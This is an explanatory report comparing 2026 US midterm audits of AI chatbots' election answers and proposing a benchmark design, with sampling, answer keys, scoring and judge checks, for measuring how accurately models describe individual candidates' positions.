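Researchers audit a chatbot by putting voters' questions to the product the public uses and scoring the replies. Several organisations audited chatbots during the 2026 US midterm campaign and reported headline failure rates from 0% to 90%. The rates differ largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures. Most questions were about how to vote or the news, and few were about candidates' positions.

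### What an audit adds and loses

An audit tests live search along with the model, so it can find search errors that a test supplying the right page would miss. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT had copied the mistake from a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated and is run by a man who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

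An audit also covers the company's standing instructions and safeguards. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. Those answers came through APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that when reporters tried a few of the questions on the consumer versions, Gemini and Meta AI consistently gave stock answers that were not very informative but not wrong. Results from APIs, such as those Cen and colleagues collected that year, may therefore differ from what voters saw.

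Audits of the consumer product usually start from a blank account, while regular users have a history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT with its memory of the user switched on and off. Judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright, but memory significantly changed the structure of the answers.

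The auditor gives up control over the evidence and the model version. Companies can change a product during the audit, or because of it. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organization's research on German state elections in 2024 led to better safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot. Better safeguards are good for voters, but they mean nobody can repeat the original test.

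### Forum AI's study

*Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, reports that a chatbot's answer about the midterms has a 90% chance of a material flaw. The company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. The prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care and other subjects in the news.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that about 30% of all the answers, and nearly 36% of answers to election questions, contained at least one factual error. Some errors concerned individual politicians. For example, Claude attributed two remarks on campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

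Forum AI also rated whether each answer was politically neutral, and almost a quarter failed. Among each chatbot's failures that leaned left or right, the table gives the share that leaned in the more common direction for that chatbot. The shares for all topics come from ratios Forum AI published, such as ChatGPT's 16 left-leaning failures for every right-leaning one.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error, all topics | Direction of lean, all topics | Direction of lean, election questions |
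|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 94% left | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | 83% left | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | 93% left | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | 80% right | 76% right |

Forum AI writes that the pattern "hardened" on election questions, but by these figures it did so only for Claude and Gemini. The percentages also don't measure how often a chatbot gave slanted answers. A chatbot with 12 left-leaning failures and 1 right-leaning failure in 1,000 answers would score 92% left. One with 180 left-leaning and 120 right-leaning failures in 1,000 answers would score only 60% left, although it gave far more slanted answers.

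The neutrality examples mostly concern the chatbots' own opinions, not their descriptions of politicians' positions. In one pair of prompts, one stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT failed both by agreeing with each one, Grok failed both by taking the right-wing view each time, and Claude and Gemini passed.

### How the AI judges worked

AI judges graded the answers that Forum AI calls "expert-judged". Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company builds these judges. Staff first interview experts about what a good answer to a hard political question looks like and turn the interviews into written criteria. The experts then apply the criteria to real chatbot answers, and staff revise the criteria until the experts' ratings are consistent. Finally, staff calibrate language models on the experts'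 ratings and the reasoning behind them. Forum AI sends the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership.

For NewsBench, the judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. How good this is depends on how often the experts fail an answer. If they fail a quarter of answers for neutrality, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 75% of the time.

### What the 90% combines

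An answer counts towards the 90% if it contains a factual error, clearly favours one side or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. Citing such an outlet is only weak evidence that an answer is inaccurate. For example, Claude cited the Chinese state-run Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, but its answer may still have been right.

The published parts don't easily add up to 90%. About 36% of election answers had a factual error. Across all topics, just under 25% failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had two of these faults, the total would be

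36 + 25 + 15 = 76%.

Therefore, either election answers failed more often than average on neutrality or sources, or the 90% figure also counts other sourcing problems. Bloomberg Law wrote that answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection", which could include such problems. More than 45% of all answers cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank. *Introducing NewsBench* doesn't break down the 90%, so the 36% figure is more useful for judging accuracy.

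Forum AI has a commercial interest in such results. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), the company charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and supplies AI companies with training data. Some of its experts own shares in it. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with all four chatbots in the study. Forum AI argues that commercial incentives prevent AI companies from grading their own products objectively, but it has an incentive to report alarming results because they create demand for evaluation. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent group to regrade a sample of the answers.

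### Voting procedure

Questions about voting procedure are easier to score because election offices publish the answers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In September and October 2025, 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281 contained a false claim. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 answers did.

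Part of this fall may come from changes in the test. The first round covered six states, with questions on how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The second covered only three of those states and added questions on mail voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting. Around 2 February, Google also began replacing its written summaries with bare lists of links, which make almost no claims that could be false. All 79 answers from one of the second round's three test conditions were such lists, as were many from another.

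ChatGPT's improvement is harder to dismiss, because it still wrote full answers. But its true error rate could be above zero even though the sample contained no errors. In such cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of answers, so 150 answers without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of 2%. The limit would be higher here, since the researchers asked the same few questions repeatedly.

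Later audits did find errors. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked 15 questions in each of ten states, chosen partly for recent rule changes and lawsuits. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or false, and 29% were outdated, false or missing something a voter needed. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or false. They queried five of the six models through APIs with web search on, so some of the consumer products' safeguards may have been missing.

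*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study for the group Innovating for the Public Good. The firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. It used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as its questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was outdated or wrong in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

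### The companies' replies

Schaul and Duncan collected the companies' responses to the Post's own test, which had found similar problems that autumn. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can check them. Google said its systems automatically compare claims with trusted data. None of the quoted replies disputed the Post's figures.

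OpenAI and Anthropic also pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that supplies official voting information. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, OpenAI's partnership covers registration, voting locations, deadlines and other logistics, and was due to begin in the autumn. Audits from the spring and the autumn may therefore have tested different versions of ChatGPT. Information about voting logistics also won't help a chatbot describe candidates' policy positions.

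### Why the error rates can't be compared

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, 2025 | Registration and election dates | Any false claim | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, 2026 | The same, plus other procedures and lists of candidates | Any false claim | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or false | 12% |
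| Gardner | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Forum AI | Elections, as part of a study of news | At least one factual error | 36% |

"When is the primary in Michigan?" has a one-line answer. An answer about a campaign or a poll may contain twenty dates, numbers and names, each of which could be wrong. If each claim has a probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

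1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 33% chance. The first figure is close to States United's 2025 rates and the second to Forum AI's 36%, even though the calculation assumes that every claim is equally reliable. Real errors aren't independent, but auditors could remove much of the effect of answer length by reporting errors per claim as well as per answer.

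Failure rates also depend on how the auditor treats missing answers. The Post asked chatbots for voter guides for an address in every US county, and 48% of the guides named no congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one. The failure rate is therefore about 11% of all guides if only wrong districts count, and about 59% if missing districts count too. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that named a wrong district least often, but only because it usually didn't name one.

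The chatbots' ranking is more consistent across audits than the rates are. Using different questions and graders, Forum AI, Gardner, and de la Fuente and colleagues all found ChatGPT clearly more accurate than Claude. But these results apply only to the versions tested. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for example, used the Claude model available without a subscription.

### Results on candidates

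None of the rates in the table measures how accurately a chatbot describes what a candidate supports. States United asked the easier question of who was running, and its 0% error rate doesn't count omissions. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. The samples were probably small, since 35.7% matches 5 out of 14. Arizona, where at least nine people were running for governor, accounted for many of the omissions. Voters can't ask about the positions of candidates they don't know are running. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on* that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat without mentioning third-party candidates.

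Some of the Post's voter guides included people who weren't in the race. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed two people as US Senate candidates who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. Even an accurate description of their policies would not have helped a voter choose a senator.

The study for Innovating for the Public Good comes closest to testing how accurately chatbots describe candidates' policy positions. It covered every candidate in 63 close races and asked about policy platforms and comparisons between candidates, among other topics. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. But these figures also cover answers about projected winners, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and voting rules, and Gardner gives no separate rate for platforms. If a fifth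 of the answers concerned platforms, the share of those with a clear error could be anywhere from zero to about 25%.

Campaign websites, the most direct record of what candidates say they support, made up 4.6% of the citations in the study's chatbot answers, compared with 17% for local and regional news. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, the share from reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, and the share from local news rose to 31%. A hostile question can therefore lead the model to draw on different evidence about the same person. The study used only attacks on Democrats, so its results may not apply to attacks on Republicans.

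None of these 2026 audits reports a score for how accurately models describe candidates' positions, measured against a record such as votes or questionnaire answers. The nearest equivalent is the 2025 test of the German tools Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, which used parties' official answers as the record. Other US projects may supply such a score. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) write in *Inside AI's election news diet* that several audits, including MIT's LLM Election Observatory, are examining how accurately models answered questions about the midterms and how their answers varied with a voter's preferences. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned comparison of VoteMate, a tool for voters, with leading language models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of question each will answer.

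## How to build a benchmark for individual candidates

This section proposes a design for testing how accurately a model describes individual candidates' positions, and whether it is less accurate for one party's candidates. Researchers have tried most parts of the design separately, often on parties or on subjects outside politics, but no one has tested them together. The design assumes a system with two main parties, such as the American one.

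### Choosing the politicians

The researcher should draw candidates at random from a full list of people on the ballot, because a hand-picked set of well-known names would make the model look better than it is. Such lists are easy to compile for Congress. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) covers 888 House candidates from the elections of 2023 to 2025, two for each seat, but for state legislatures in 2024 it found only 10,098 of 11,718 candidates, or about 86%. The missing candidates are probably more obscure than the rest, so a sample from an incomplete list would overstate accuracy.

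For each office, the researcher should sample incumbents and challengers separately within each party, in the same proportions for both parties. Otherwise, the party with more first-time candidates could score lower for that reason alone.

The sample also needs positions on which politicians depart from their party, because a baseline that guesses from party alone gets all the others right. To find them, the researcher can compare each politician's votes and questionnaire answers with those of party colleagues, and flag any position that fewer than a fifth of them share. This will find little-known dissenters as well as famous ones like Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, whom Wu and colleagues used to show that their abortion scale was plausible.

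Departures are rare, so the benchmark should include more of them than a random sample would, then correct for this in the overall score. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary positions right and 40% of departures, and one real position in ten is a departure. Its accuracy on a random sample would be

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

If departures make up a third of the benchmark, the raw score is only 73%. The researcher should publish the weighted 85% along with the separate scores of 90% and 40%.

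### Writing the answer key

Each item consists of a politician, a policy question, a date, an answer and the sources for that answer. The date belongs in the question, as in "As of 1 October 2026, does she support a cap on rent increases?" *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a Japanese benchmark that attaches a reference date to every claim. The answers to 46% of its questions could change over time.

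Each answer should rest on at least two sources, because a single article can be wrong. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) assembled a pool of articles for questions about the US midterms, and one of them misattributed views about the 9/11 attacks to Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate. The sources must also be independent, because a news story that repeats a press release adds no further evidence.

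The researcher should decide which kinds of sources to accept before looking anything up. Niwa and colleagues accepted only websites on a fixed list, such as those of government bodies and established newspapers, and excluded two fact-checking sites that might already contain a verdict. This choice can change the results. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked claims in biographies using only the person's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of methods changed.

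Requiring two sources for every position would exclude many challengers, whose websites may be the only record of their views. The benchmark should keep positions that have only one source, but label them and score them separately. The other labels describe how a position's sources relate to each other.

| Label | What the sources show | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | At least two independent sources agree | The position |
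| Single source | Only one source gives a position | The position, scored separately |
| Changed | The politician held one view earlier and another later | The view held on the item's date |
| Conflicting | A vote and a statement from the same period disagree | Both, with their dates |
| Unsettled | No source gives a clear position | That the record doesn't settle it |

Two people should write each entry independently, and a third should resolve any differences.

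### Asking for the same fact in three ways

The benchmark should test each fact with a question about one politician, a comparison between two, and a request for an open-ended summary, each in a new conversation. Attia and Chudziak found that models can rank parties correctly while getting most of their levels wrong, and the same could be true of individuals.

For comparisons, both politicians should come from the same party, because otherwise a model can usually guess the answer from the party label. The first two forms should end with an answer in a fixed format so that a program can read it reliably. Open summaries should not require a fixed format, since voters don't ask for one. All three forms test the same underlying fact, so their scores must be kept separate. Adding them together would make the benchmark look three times as large as it is.

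A smaller set of questions should contain a false premise, such as why a senator opposed a bill she voted for. Voters who have seen a misleading advert may well ask questions like these. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on questions from recent BBC articles. On its questions for the US and Canada, accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70% when the questions contained one altered fact.

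### A worked example: Susan Collins on guns

Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, is a convenient example because her position on guns in 2022 differed from most Republican senators' positions. On 12 June 2022 she was one of twenty senators who announced a plan that included extra background checks for gun buyers under 21 and money for state "red flag" programmes, which let courts order guns taken from people judged dangerous. On 23 June the Senate passed the resulting bill, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, by 65 votes to 33. The official roll call lists Collins among the 15 Republicans who voted yes.

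The item for the under-21 checks, dated 1 July 2022, is therefore "supports", with the joint statement and the roll call as its sources. The roll call alone is not enough because the law was a package of measures. A program that searches for the law by its bill number, S. 2938, could also pick up the wrong text, because that number first belonged to a proposal to name a courthouse in Florida.

The three forms of the question could be:

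- **Single position:** "As of 1 July 2022, did Susan Collins support or oppose extra background checks for gun buyers under 21?"
- **Comparison:** "Which of these Republican senators voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in June 2022, Susan Collins or Ted Cruz?"
- **Open summary:** "As of 1 July 2022, where did Susan Collins stand on gun policy?"

A model could answer this comparison from the two senators' reputations. Todd Young and Mike Braun would make a harder pair because both were Republican senators from Indiana at the time, but Young voted for the law and Braun voted against it.

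Suppose a model answers the third question with this invented summary:

> Collins decided to vote for the 2022 gun law after meeting families from Uvalde. She supports background checks on every gun sale, and in 2013 she voted to ban assault weapons.

The grader splits the summary into four claims and compares each with the key, which also contains two votes from 17 April 2013.

| Claim | What the key contains | Mark |
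|---|---|---|
| She voted for the 2022 gun law | A yes vote on 23 June 2022 | Correct |
| She decided after meeting families from Uvalde | Nothing about such a meeting or its effect | Unsupported |
| She supports background checks on every gun sale | A 2013 vote for checks at gun shows and online, with an exception for sales between friends and relatives | Too strong |
| She voted to ban assault weapons in 2013 | A no vote on the ban | Reversed |

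A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Collins may have met such families, but the approved sources don't show that this decided her vote. The last two marks are separate because one error is more serious than the other. A voter who believes the third claim understands Collins's general position but is wrong about the limit, while a voter who believes the fourth thinks she is on the opposite side.

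The 2013 votes show only what Collins did that year. A claim that she still opposed a ban in July 2022 would need a more recent source.

### What claim-by-claim scoring misses

Even careful people disagree about how to label claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two of its authors independently labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.50, which implies that they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Both judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims at all. Value judgements such as "a sensible voice on guns" cause this kind of problem, so graders should set them aside to be handled separately as valence questions.

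A model can also raise its share of correct claims by adding safe facts, such as that Collins is a Republican from Maine. In the benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, the average answer had about 11 claims, and only a quarter of all claims answered the question directly. The grader should mark the claims that directly answer the question and score them separately.

Omissions leave no text in the summary to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, so the researcher has to check for them separately, against a list of important facts written before seeing any answers. For Collins on 1 July 2022, the list might contain:

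1. She voted for the 2022 law.
2. She backed extra checks for buyers under 21.
3. She backed money for state red-flag programmes.
4. She voted in 2013 for checks at gun shows and online.
5. She voted in 2013 against a ban on assault weapons.

The invented summary reports the first fact correctly, gets the fourth and fifth wrong, and omits the second and third. Its omission rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The wrong claims already count as errors, so the grader shouldn't count them again as omissions.

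If a model does the grading, a benchmark should separately check whether the reference answer supports each claim in the response and whether the response covers each part of the reference. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judge models responses that left out half of what a reference answer contained. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these responses as incomplete when it split the response into claims and checked each one, but 87% when it split the reference and looked for each part in the response. Splitting the response still worked well for catching common misconceptions. When one prompt asked for both checks, the figure for incomplete responses fell to 61%.

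Zhang's test counted an answer as incomplete if any part was missing. Voters don't need every detail, so the choice of facts to look for matters more here than the method of checking answers for them. People from both parties should choose the facts, and the list should include only those that most people in each group consider important. Otherwise a researcher could make a model look biased by listing more flattering facts for one side.

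### When declining is the better answer

The benchmark can score single-position questions and comparisons by the same rule as the claims in an evaluative answer. A correct answer adds 1 point, declining adds 0 and a wrong answer subtracts c points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed penalties of this kind for language-model tests in general. The penalty is t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2.

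The penalty can change which model comes first. Suppose two models answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 70 | 40 | −50 |
| Model B | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76 | 72 | 64 | 40 |

Model A scores higher only when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is zero or small. No single value of c is right for every voter, since some will check an answer and others won't. The researcher should publish the three counts for each party, along with scores at several penalties. A model that declines to answer far more often about Republicans than about Democrats serves Republican voters worse, even if the answers it does give are equally accurate for both parties.

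It is harder to decide whether to tell the model about the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate. Larger models may do better. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

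The simplest solution is to run the main test with ordinary questions that don't mention the penalty, because voters won't mention one either. A second run can include the rule in the questions to test whether the model follows it.

A benchmark needs a separate score for issues on which a candidate has never taken a position, measuring how often a model attributes a firm one to them. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems that answer from a supplied collection of documents, and included 18 questions that the documents didn't answer. The systems were 97% to 98% accurate when they answered, but the share of unanswerable questions they answered ranged from 17% to 98%. The researchers work for the company whose system had the lowest rate, and 18 questions are too few to separate it from the system with the second-lowest rate, but the difference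 between 17% and 98% is far too large to be chance. Peters and colleagues found a related weakness in descriptions of parties, where models often failed to mention that a passage was vague.

### How many politicians the test needs

A benchmark that is meant to find partisan skew must be large enough to detect a gap that matters. Suppose a model is about 85% accurate overall, and the researcher wants to detect a gap of 5 points between the parties, such as 87.5% against 82.5%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is, which is called 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to plan language-model tests this way. For two separate groups of items, the number needed per party is

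n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. With p₁ = 0.875 and p₂ = 0.825, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.109 + 0.144) / 0.0025 ≈ 800.

These 800 items must be independent, and items about the same politician are not. A model that has read little about a candidate will tend to get several of her positions wrong. If each politician has m items and the correlation between the results for two of them is ρ (rho), the researcher must multiply the number of items by

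1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 items per politician and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The benchmark then needs about 1,560 items per party, or 78 politicians. The next table shows how these totals change with the number of items per politician and the correlation.

| Items per politician | Politicians per party if ρ = 0.05 | Items per party | Politicians per party if ρ = 0.20 | Items per party |
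|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 192 | 960 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 10 | 116 | 1,160 | 224 | 2,240 |
| 20 | 78 | 1,560 | 192 | 3,840 |
| 40 | 59 | 2,360 | 176 | 7,040 |

If the correlation is high, extra questions about the same people add very little, and the researcher should look for more politicians instead.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, since no published estimate for politicians is available. Estimates from other subjects vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project and about 0.74 between maths problems built from the same template. A pilot study can supply a better figure. Qiu recommends including at least 15 sources (here, politicians) with several problems each, because predictions from smaller pilots were much less reliable. The correlation also differs between models,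 so a pilot with one model is only a rough guide to another.

Neither party has 78 senators, so a benchmark of this size has to include House members or state politicians. It could instead cover every sitting senator. Fewer politicians would then be enough, because the result would no longer depend on which ones happened to be chosen, but it would apply only to the current Senate.

With fewer items per party, only larger gaps in accuracy between parties can be detected. For positions that depart from the party line, where accuracy might be near 50%, detecting a 15-point gap would take about 170 independent items per party, and detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 1,600. Comparing two models is easier because both can answer the same items. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each item, which removes much of the noise caused by some items being harder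 than others.

The cost is manageable for a research group. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have three professional annotators check each claim. At that rate, checking 3,120 items for the two parties would cost about $23,400, and researchers could use the same answer key for any number of models. Open summaries cost more because every model produces new claims. Five summaries for each of 156 politicians, with 11 claims per summary, would contain 8,580 claims. Checking them would cost about $64,000 for each model, so other models will have to do most of that grading.

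### Checking the judges

Judge models make too many mistakes to use without checking their verdicts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed whether sources fully supported 80 claims, and a judge model agreed with them 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had not. Agreement was higher in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), at 80% to 95%, but one of its three judges accepted unsupported claims more than twice as often as it rejected supported ones. Niwa and colleagues found that all six models they tested were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. Judges may therefore be least accurate on the claims that matter most to voters.

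An error-prone judge can also create a partisan gap. Suppose 15% of a model's claims about each party are wrong, and the judge misses one in ten of the errors about Democrats and four in ten of those about Republicans. The measured error rates will be

0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5% and 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%.

The model appears to be 4.5 points less accurate about Democrats than Republicans, although it is equally accurate about both. This false gap is almost as large as the gap the benchmark is meant to detect. The judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem, which is why *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check a model annotator's errors separately for each class of answer.

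Studies of political topics give more reason to doubt the reliability of model judges. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had two judge models score the stance of 27,828 answers, and their scores on gun control correlated at only 0.40. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judge models correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of how far 100 answers leaned left or right. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that the choice of judge materially affected its comparison of the two encyclopaedias' neutrality. Agreement should be better when judges check a claim against a dated key, which is easier than judging an answer's lean, but someone has to confirm this.

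At least two Democrats and two Republicans should do that check, independently marking the same few hundred claims with the same key. The human raters in the sycophancy study were three volunteers from the researchers' own lab, and an academic lab is unlikely to match the electorate's politics. The sample should include about 100 wrong claims for each party, which is enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example.

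Raters should give most claims about votes the same mark. If Democratic and Republican raters keep disagreeing about a claim, it probably contains a value judgment, or the answer key is ambiguous. The researcher should remove such claims from the accuracy score and report how many there were. Disagreement about tone is normal, so the researcher should keep the two groups' tone ratings separate.

Several judge models are better than one, but they can share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges from different parts of the political range it had observed among models, and tested them on answers written to be clearly left-wing, clearly right-wing or balanced. The judges gave average scores of 50 to the left-wing answer, −62 to the right-wing one and 16 to the balanced one, which put the balanced answer somewhat to the left. For a candidate benchmark, a researcher can run a similar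 check on how well the judges assess accuracy, by planting the same kinds of error in correct summaries about both parties and counting how many the judges find for each.

### Renewing the items

A published answer key will eventually enter training data, and models could then score well by repeating it. The researcher should keep part of the key private and add new items regularly. The researcher should also indicate in each result which items date from before or after the model's training cutoff.

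The most useful additions to a benchmark are new votes that split a party, first statements by new candidates, and changes of position. A recent date isn't enough to make an item a new test, because most politicians, like most parties, keep most of their positions. The 2022 gun law was a good test because it divided the Republicans and came after ChatGPT-3.5's training data ended.

When the model has live search or a supplied text, the later items test whether it finds and uses the new evidence. A model answering from memory can at best decline to answer about a recent change or give the old position with its date. If it states the old position as current, the answer is wrong, and the researcher should report how often this happens.

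Old items can stay in the benchmark as long as each question includes its original date. They also help to compare scores over time. Suppose a model is tested on both sets in the same week and scores 85% on last year's items and 80% on this year's. The new set is then about 5 points harder for that model. If several models show a similar difference, a new model's 82% on this year's items is roughly equivalent to 87% on last year's. Without this overlap, a harder set of questions could be mistaken for a decline in accuracy.
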